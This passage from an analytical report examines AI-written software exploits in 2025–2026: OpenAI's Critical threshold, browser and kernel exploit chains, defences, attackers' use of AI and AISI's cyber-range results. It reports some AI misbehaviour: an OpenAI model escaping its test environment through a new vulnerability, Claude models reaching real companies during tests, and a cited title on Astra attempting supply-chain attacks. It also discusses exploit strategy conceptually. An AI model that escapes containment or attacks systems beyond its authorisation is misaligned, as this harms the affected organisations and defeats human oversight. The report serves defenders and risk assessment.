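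A list of fixed bugs also isn't evidence that anyone joined them into a chain. For the Chrome attack, the evidence of chaining comes from Anthropic's own demonstration, whereas Google paid XBOW specifically for a full chain. The Android case has the weakest outside support, because The Hacker News found no public record of the fix.

Earlier evidence suggests the claim of autonomy is at least roughly true. GLM-5.3, which is probably a weaker model, had already built its Firefox attacks alone, and Epoch AI described what the model was given and what it had to do itself. If GLM-5.3 could plan a chain, Anthropic's best internal model very likely could too.

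But that comparison has limits. GLM-5.3 could start from published fixes, and Epoch's attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. XBOW succeeded on Chrome for less than half that, using a different model directed by an expert. Human direction may still have mattered on the hardest targets in the summer of 2026, but the difference between the models could explain the results just as well.

In April, people helped Mythos Preview turn browser exploits into full chains. Anthropic's clearest example combined four bugs. If the October attacks needed only a prompt, this help became unnecessary within about half a year. Full transcripts of the runs, including the failed ones, would show whether a prompt was enough. So would an account of how many runs the researchers started and which results they chose to pursue.

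### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had made a more formal claim about autonomy in September. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI places a model at that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, and write working exploits for them.
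- It can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The word "hardened" excludes most results from before 2026. A JavaScript engine without its sandbox wouldn't count. Neither would the FreeBSD server that Mythos Preview took over, because its kernel loaded at a predictable address. The word "zero-day" excludes exploits for known bugs, so even a perfect score on *ExploitBench* wouldn't count.

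The condition about human intervention also excludes XBOW's chain. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so GPT-5.6 Sol was below that level, even though one expert directing Sol had already produced a full Chrome chain in six days. The threshold depends on whether a model needs an expert, which makes sense if the main worry is attackers without expertise or a model acting on its own. But it is a poor guide to what a skilled criminal group can do with a model just below the threshold.

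OpenAI announced the rating on September 1, two days before it released Astra. The main evidence came from two tests led by security experts. In one, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. In the other, it combined several bugs in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the system.

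Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra first succeeded in the browser test after 29 hours, but investigators then discovered that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the official stable release. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release, for a total of 41 hours. The operating system exploit took less than 12 hours.

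The mistake shows how easily a test on a "hardened" target can go wrong, even when the test is meant to measure performance against one. It also gives a rough idea of how much the missing protections mattered, since they delayed this model by half a day. A person might have taken much longer, or the missing protections might have been minor, but outsiders can't tell without the browser's name. OpenAI has reported the bugs to the makers and is withholding product names and technical details while some systems may still be unpatched.

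OpenAI's announcement also leaves out what the experts did while Astra worked. They may only have set the tasks and checked the results, but "expert-led" could also mean they made suggestions along the way, which the first condition doesn't allow. In plain language, the company describes Astra as able to do this "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker standard than no human intervention. XBOW's agents also worked that way for long stretches.

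In outside tests reported in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found a memory-corruption bug in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit for it. The exploit lets an attacker who can reach the server over a network run commands with the database's privileges and read its data. The bug affected several release lines, including the latest. Irregular also reports native code execution through a browser's JavaScript engine, which alone doesn't let an attacker escape the process sandbox.

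The published examples of finished zero-day exploits cover a browser, an operating system and a database. Whether three systems count as "many" is a matter of judgement, and the examples don't cover every level of severity, so the evidence doesn't meet a strict reading of the first condition. But a safety threshold probably shouldn't be read that strictly, because waiting for proof on dozens of critical systems would mean discovering the dangerous capability long after the model had it. Success against three such different targets also makes it unlikely that Astra just happened to be good at one of them.

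OpenAI also has reasons both to want and to avoid a Critical rating. The rating advertises the model's power, but under the framework it also requires stronger safeguards during development, not only at release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these safeguards. It initially restricted Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers, so the published exploit results show what approved users could get from the model, not what ordinary customers could. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

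In December, Britain's AI Security Institute said that the success of both Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, against the institute's hardest simulated company network supports the Critical rating. This is the best outside support for GPT-6.2 Astra's rating, but it bears mainly on the second condition, which concerns whole attacks. It is weaker evidence on whether the newer model writes better exploits for browsers or kernels.

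On November 5, OpenAI also introduced a specialised model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find vulnerabilities, validate that they are exploitable and develop fixes, while staying within the scope that researchers set. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, but OpenAI deliberately trained GPT‑6 Cyber in part of that skill, since the surest way to validate that a bug is exploitable is to exploit it.

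## How defenders changed software and patching, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Mythos Preview had found 271 of these, and Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that it had fixed them all in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing.

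### What the 271 fixes covered

Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 on risky code some years earlier, but they raised too many false alarms. Agents solved this problem because they can run tests and dismiss suspected bugs that they can't reproduce. Mozilla assigns each agent a file, tells the agent that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that triggers it. Many agents work in parallel on top of Mozilla's existing fuzzing system. Mozilla built this system with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

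Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives a high rating to a bug with symptoms such as a use-after-free if ordinary browsing can trigger it. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check, because it assumes that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort, and it uses the time saved to fix more bugs.

Mozilla published 12 of the reports behind its recent fixes. Several describe sandbox escapes, which work only if the attacker has already used another bug to take over the content process that handles a web page. In one, the content process can send an image to the privileged parent process as wallpaper, and the parent decodes it. An attacker would also need a bug in the image decoder to escape the sandbox this way. The flaw would be hard to find with a fuzzer, because decoding a harmless image causes no crash.

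Mozilla's logs also show that the models tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox through prototype pollution, and that an earlier change to the browser stopped them. JavaScript objects take default properties from a shared template, called a prototype, so an attacker who alters the prototype can change how other code in the privileged process behaves. Researchers had escaped the sandbox this way several times, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes so that scripts couldn't alter them, rather than fixing each escape separately.

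### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues had argued in April that defences of this kind would last better than others. Many defences make an attack tedious rather than impossible. Carlini and colleagues expected these to weaken, because a model can work through dull steps that would make a person give up. They expected hard barriers to keep their value, and named KASLR and non-executable memory as examples.

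Later results support the first half of the argument. Mozilla routinely hides security fixes among ordinary changes, but GLM-5.3 still found and used them. Mythos Preview triggered most of the bugs in Anthropic's Windows test without source code. Hidden fixes and missing source code mainly slow an attacker down.

The second half is less clear, because neither barrier stops an attack outright. Attackers can get around non-executable memory by reusing existing code, and Mythos Preview used an information leak to defeat KASLR in some of the same assessment's Linux exploits.

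KASLR is a hard barrier only in that persistence alone rarely defeats it, so an attacker usually needs a second bug. Mythos Preview needed one memory-corruption bug to exploit FreeBSD's unrandomised kernel, but many of its Linux exploits needed two to four bugs. The ipset exploit was an exception because it didn't need a kernel address.

The protection KASLR gives therefore depends on how hard it is to find the extra bug, and models have made bugs much easier to find. The benchmark results are consistent with this. Most of Mythos Preview's *ExploitGym* successes disappeared when defences were turned on, although chance explains part of the drop. The V8 heap sandbox was Mythos Preview's main obstacle in *ExploitBench*, but GPT-6 Astra later achieved code execution in every task, which suggests that an unchanged defence can fail against a newer model.

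### Rust and what it leaves out

Developers can also remove the bugs that these barriers are meant to contain. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents most memory errors by checking code before it runs. Chrome 139 switched to a memory-safe decoder for PNG images in 2025, and Chrome now uses Rust for BMP images as well. The Chromium Projects' *Chrome Security 2026 Q2 Update* (2026) also describes an experiment with Rust in the part of the browser process that enforces site isolation. Image decoders are a sensible place to start because they parse complicated files from untrusted sources. XBOW's August chain escaped the V8 sandbox through the decoder for another format, animated WebP.

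The vast majority of Chrome is still C++. Google is replacing bare pointers in this code with spans, which store a block's length as well as its address so that the program can check each access. In late 2025, compiler warnings about unsafe buffers covered 78% of the C++ code that Chrome's developers and their close partners maintain. By July 2026, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), 97% of Chrome's own code passed the strict version of these checks. The two figures cover slightly different code, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Google expects runtime checks to bring diminishing returns within a few years, partly because they slow the browser, and sees Rust as the long-term solution.

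Even a complete rewrite in a memory-safe language would leave some bugs. Mythos Preview found an out-of-bounds write in a virtual-machine monitor that was already written in such a language, but the bug was in code that handled raw pointers. Rust also can't prevent mistakes in a program's logic, such as the wolfSSL certificate bug or the errors in V8's compiler.

### An exploit on a Mac with memory tagging

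Apple's memory tagging, which checks that a pointer matches the block of memory it refers to, is the strongest recent defence for existing C and C++ code. Calif bypassed it in spring 2026. Calif researcher Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25 with help from Mythos Preview, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. The exploit used two vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and kernel memory tagging switched on. Calif knew of no earlier public exploit of the macOS kernel on hardware with this defence.

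Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly, which Calif attributes to their belonging to known types, and it helped throughout. But getting past a new defence was hard for the model, and Calif credits human experts with that part. The exploit is a data-only attack, which explains how it avoids checks on code pointers but not how it avoids the tag check. Calif withheld the details until Apple had fixed the bugs.

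Six days is very little time compared with the five years Apple spent building the defence. Calif's result is consistent with Apple's own tests, because Apple's team had tried to rebuild complete attacks on iPhones. Calif's exploit needs a program already running on the Mac, so a remote attacker would first have to get one running there.

*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the attack on a later version of macOS, using an agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The agent started from the known bugs and worked for 43 hours over five days, with Suiche commenting on its progress. It found a way to write to kernel memory but never got full control. The attack needed an address that changes with every restart, and the leak usually returned nothing useful because the target was a quiet virtual machine with little old data left in memory. The agent worked out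 the kernel's position on nine restarts, but not reliably.

Tagging may not have been active in that virtual machine, so the failure is weak evidence about tagging. It is better evidence that randomisation can delay a persistent agent for days when the agent has no good leak. The agent wrote the published account, so the details warrant some caution.

### Getting fixes onto users' machines

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Each fix could help an attacker during the patch gap, so Google has also been trying to release fixes faster.

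Google began shortening the wait between a public fix and its release in Chrome well before language models. The median wait fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78, according to Google figures quoted by Spadafora in *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*. On September 8, 2026, Chrome moved from a new major version every four weeks to one every two. Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are also moving to shorter cycles (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). Chrome releases security updates between major versions, and in July Google was testing two of these a week.

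If those two releases were evenly spaced, a fix that was ready to ship and became public at a random moment would wait an average of 1.75 days for the next release. GLM-5.3 took between half a day and two days to build each of its Firefox attacks. An attacker that fast could still sometimes finish an attack before the fix shipped, although GLM-5.3's attacks on Chrome failed.

Chrome downloads updates automatically but applies them only when it restarts. Google needs one to two days to triage, fix, test and release, and says the wait for a restart can add significantly to the risk. It gives no figure for how long users take to restart. On Windows, installation took about a day for most computers in 2008 and about a week under Microsoft's staged service for organisations.

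To apply updates sooner, Chrome 150 on Macs restarts automatically if an update is ready and the user has closed every window. Google is also developing a way to replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser is running, which would make most full restarts unnecessary.

### Whether the bugs are running out

All this fixing will eventually make software harder to attack if developers remove bugs faster than they add them. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* presents a formula from the security specialist Dan Geer for estimating how many there were to begin with. It assumes that two searches are equally thorough, so that each finds the same share of the bugs present when it starts. Suppose the first finds 80 and the second finds 60. The second found a quarter fewer, so the first must have removed a quarter of the bugs, and the original total was 320.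 In general,

N₀ = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

where N₀ is the original number of bugs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found in each search. In this example, 180 would remain after both.

The formula fails for Firefox. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview then found 271, which gives an estimated original total of about minus two. The second search used a stronger model and a more developed system, so it found bugs that the first had no real chance of finding. Mozilla later acknowledged that it had not yet found all of Firefox's bugs.

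In the data-transfer tool curl, by contrast, bugs seemed to be running out. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen of them for published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found only one vulnerability. But Fort, the founder of Aisle, whose tool had also searched curl before, reports that Aisle then found six more that Mythos Preview had missed, including the oldest ever found in curl. Fort has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the case still shows that finding few bugs in a search doesn't mean few remain.

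Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, proposed another test on daniel.haxx.se (2026). If tools were finding almost every bug, only recent vulnerabilities would be left to report, so the age of reported vulnerabilities should fall towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too. Neither had started to fall by April 2026, but that was early, and clearing a backlog could raise both numbers before they drop. Stenberg also points out that any fix may introduce a new bug.

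Browsers also still had useful bugs. XBOW started building its six-day Chrome chain three days after Google announced the 1,072 fixes. GLM-5.3 found its unpublished Firefox bug months after Mozilla's record April.

Fixing even some bugs hurts attackers if they tend to find the same ones as defenders, because each fix removes a bug they might have used. TechRadar mentions an academic paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the vulnerabilities attributed to Mythos under controlled conditions. XBOW had to replace part of its chain because Google already knew about one of the bugs. In curl, by contrast, Aisle found bugs that Mythos Preview had missed. These cases are too few to work out a rediscovery rate, but there is clearly some overlap.

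### Who gains in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually. They compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now help secure much open-source software. Developers can also search new code for vulnerabilities before anyone else can attack it. Google runs AI tools on every proposed change to Chrome, and in May 2026 these tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Mozilla went further and wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees, provided defenders can fix the bugs and get the fixes to users quickly.

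Many open-source projects lack the staff to match Mozilla's effort, to which more than 100 people contributed code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives figures for 281 projects, many of them in this position. By May 22, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in these projects, and outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 fixes. Anthropic's wider count reached 629 fixes by November, but finding bugs is still much faster than fixing them.

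Models can do some of the maintainers' work too. Assessing a Chrome bug report used to take a person from five minutes to over half an hour, and by March 2026 Google had already received more reports that year than in all of 2025. Google now automates much of the assessment, and models draft fixes for most vulnerabilities for developers to review. A small project could use similar tools, but someone who knows the code still has to decide whether a fix is right.

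A pessimistic post on jyn.dev argues that attackers are improving faster than defenders, because open-weight models are spreading and fixes are harder to install than to write. Critical systems may need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an outage, and patching the Linux kernel does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. The post recommends paying for repairs and setting deadlines for them, because without these, more scanning would only add warnings.

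Optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they are describing different machines. Someone whose browser updates twice a week will probably be safer once developers work through the backlog of bugs. A hospital with a scanner that nobody updates gets no benefit from those fixes and may be worse off, because each published fix can show attackers a bug that the scanner still has.

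## Reliability and use in real intrusions

A researcher who demonstrates an exploit chooses the machine, knows exactly which software it runs and can restart it after every crash. An attacker often can't do any of this, so a laboratory exploit may need a lot of work before it is useful in a real intrusion.

### What a demonstration leaves out

An exploit used in a real intrusion has to work repeatedly, on busy machines, and on the software versions its targets run. Suppose a kernel exploit works on only one build of Linux, where it succeeds 73% of the time. If half of an attacker's target machines run that build, the exploit takes over about 36% of the targets.

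Language models may make it cheaper to write exploits for several versions of a program. GLM-5.3 built one for each of six Firefox releases at about $1,000 apiece. An attacker could pay for a new exploit with each release instead of writing one that works on all of them.

The target also has to keep running normally. An exploit leaves corrupted memory behind, and unless it repairs the damage, the program may crash minutes later when it uses that memory. A later crash matters little in a demonstration that only has to open the calculator app, but an attacker who wants to read a victim's messages for a month needs the machine to keep running.

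The attacker also has to get the exploit to the victim. A browser exploit needs the victim to open a page, and Hacktron's attack on Discord would have needed a flaw in Discord's website as well. Once inside, the attacker still has to find the valuable data and take it without triggering an alert.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An exploit chain works only if every stage does. If the stages are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* stages succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A chain of three stages that each work 90% of the time works about 73% of the time (0.9³). If each stage works 60% of the time, the chain works about 22% of the time (0.6³). For a three-stage chain to work 90% of the time, each stage must work about 96.5% of the time.

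The stages of a real exploit chain may not be independent. If a chain fails mainly on slow, busy machines, its stages will tend to fail together, and its overall success rate will be higher than the formula gives.

Retries help too, as long as a failed stage leaves the program running. One retry raises a stage's success rate from 60% to 84% (1 − 0.4²), because the stage now fails only if both attempts fail. A chain of three such stages then works 59% of the time instead of 22%. An attacker can therefore gain more by keeping failed attempts from crashing the program than by making failures slightly rarer.

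A failed exploit wastes some computing time in a laboratory, but it can end an attack on a monitored target, because defenders may notice the crash and disconnect the machine. The crash report may also reach the software's maker, who can find and fix the bug, and the attacker can then lose all future use of the zero-day.

Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

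*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Three stages at 90% each | Three stages at 60% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 73% |
| 50% | 84% | 36% |
| 100% | 73% | 22% |

If nobody is watching, an unreliable exploit is as certain to get in as a reliable one, but it takes longer. When failed attempts have consequences, the reliable exploit is more likely to succeed.

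Organisations differ greatly in how closely they watch for intrusions. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran the same simulated attack against two organisations at the same time. At a water company, staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. CISA's team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

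*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the water company's quick response stopped those attempts from going further. But IntelFusions reports that the team still took over both organisations' Windows domains, which control their accounts and computers.

### Success rates of finished exploits

Kernel exploits written by people are often unreliable. In *Playing for K(H)eaps*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested ways to make 17 exploits for real Linux heap bugs more reliable. Their best combination of techniques more than doubled success rates on average, a 136% improvement, so at least some of the original exploits must have failed more than half the time. Many of the specialists they interviewed were wrong about which techniques help.

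Even Micky's award-winning Chrome exploit failed 20–30% of the time, so high reliability is not a standard that human experts always meet.

Comparable reliability figures for AI-built exploits are scarce. The three randomised rounds in *ExploitBench* rule out the least reliable exploits, but one that works only 60% of the time would still pass all three rounds 22% of the time. The published accounts of the Chrome chains are evidence that the chains worked, but not of how often they did.

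Success rates for models are easier to find, but they measure how often a model completes a task, not how reliably the exploits it produces work. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

### Evidence from attackers

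The best-documented zero-day exploit that attackers apparently made with AI involved no memory corruption. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes it as the first such exploit the company has identified. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* says a criminal group had a Python script that bypassed two-factor login in a popular web-based administration tool. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* calls the bug a logic flaw, meaning that the program accepted something it should have checked.

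Google inferred the use of AI from the script, which contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google has "high confidence" in this judgement, but these clues don't show how much of the work people did. The group planned a large-scale attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented. The exploit is confirmed and its AI origin is likely, but its mass use is not confirmed.

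A more careful group would have deleted the comments and the invented score, so investigators are most likely to recognise AI-written exploits when the attackers are careless. A polished browser exploit might contain no such clues, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that skilled groups aren't using models this way.

AI companies can see more because they have records of what their users asked for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and nearly two-thirds had used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a network. Escapes from containers, a kind of sandbox common on servers, were rare.

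About 22.5% of the accounts used Claude for privilege escalation or for the final, damaging stage of an attack. They didn't necessarily have kernel exploits, since an attacker can also gain higher privileges with a stolen administrator password.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second half. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their sample included only Claude accounts with enough detail to classify. The study period ended just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the findings predate the jump in exploit writing.

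One of the attackers in the study got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. In this espionage campaign, a confirmed case of AI-run intrusion that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude Code ran open-source security testing tools and decided what to do next. It carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft with little need for a person at each step. According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because of how the attacker had organised the work around the model, not because of the number of techniques used.

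Other attackers have since adopted similar methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on November 24 of a marked rise since September in attacks that use agent frameworks originally built for authorised security testing. Attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

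Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same move to teams of agents. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, covers the report's most striking claim. "Weaponized" can mean only that a framework turned a flaw into an attack on a vulnerable server. That is an important step towards automated intrusion, but not evidence of a reliable exploit against a fully defended browser or kernel.

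There is less evidence about state-backed groups. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that groups from China, North Korea and Russia have used AI for vulnerability research. This makes it plausible that they also use AI to write exploits, but vulnerability research may not lead to a working exploit.

None of the confirmed cases here involves an AI-written memory-corruption exploit. One reason may be that attackers seldom need one. CISA's team got into the government services body through a web application that still had its default passwords, then took over the domain by abusing badly configured certificates. An attacker with a language model can cheaply try such methods on many more organisations.

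Official statements about the overall trend differ because they rely on different measures. In late September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. On November 3, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. The NCSC's warning three weeks later is compatible with that report, because AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses can increase even if attackers don't exploit the newly found bugs.

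### A hardened network with no planted way in

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview first completed in April, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a way in.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate, management and research use. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, and automatic protection software ran on the machines. A model started on an attack computer connected to the network, but without an account on the company's systems. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the research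 administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows stores.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

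In April, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on AISI's earlier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. If every step had been equally hard and independent, that 30% completion rate would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. Even a small error rate per step can therefore make a long attack likely to fail, which makes the December results more impressive.

Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove perfect reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. All the runs also took place on the same network.

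The conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error in a router let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services and the servers that control accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September onward.

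The lack of active defenders probably matters most. The protection software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. A model could therefore spend many hours testing ideas, and a failed experiment rarely had to end the attack. In CISA's exercise, the water company disconnected machines within 20 minutes, though the government services body would have given the models all the time they needed. The models might also have worked more quietly if they had expected a response.

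Still, AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks. The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography, and conducted the whole intrusion without human help. However, recovering a password hash doesn't necessarily require a memory-corruption exploit.

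### Tests that reached real companies

Models also broke into real systems in 2026 without any attacker directing them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials.

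Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models relied largely on ordinary weaknesses rather than new exploits. In a separate case, an OpenAI model under test used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave its test environment.

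These incidents are unusually good evidence about methods because the testers could read records of what the models did, rather than infer it from a script left behind. The models that entered real companies were among the most capable available, but they mostly used easy methods to get in. A model with a working password doesn't need an exploit, so the method it chooses in an intrusion can understate its ability to write one.
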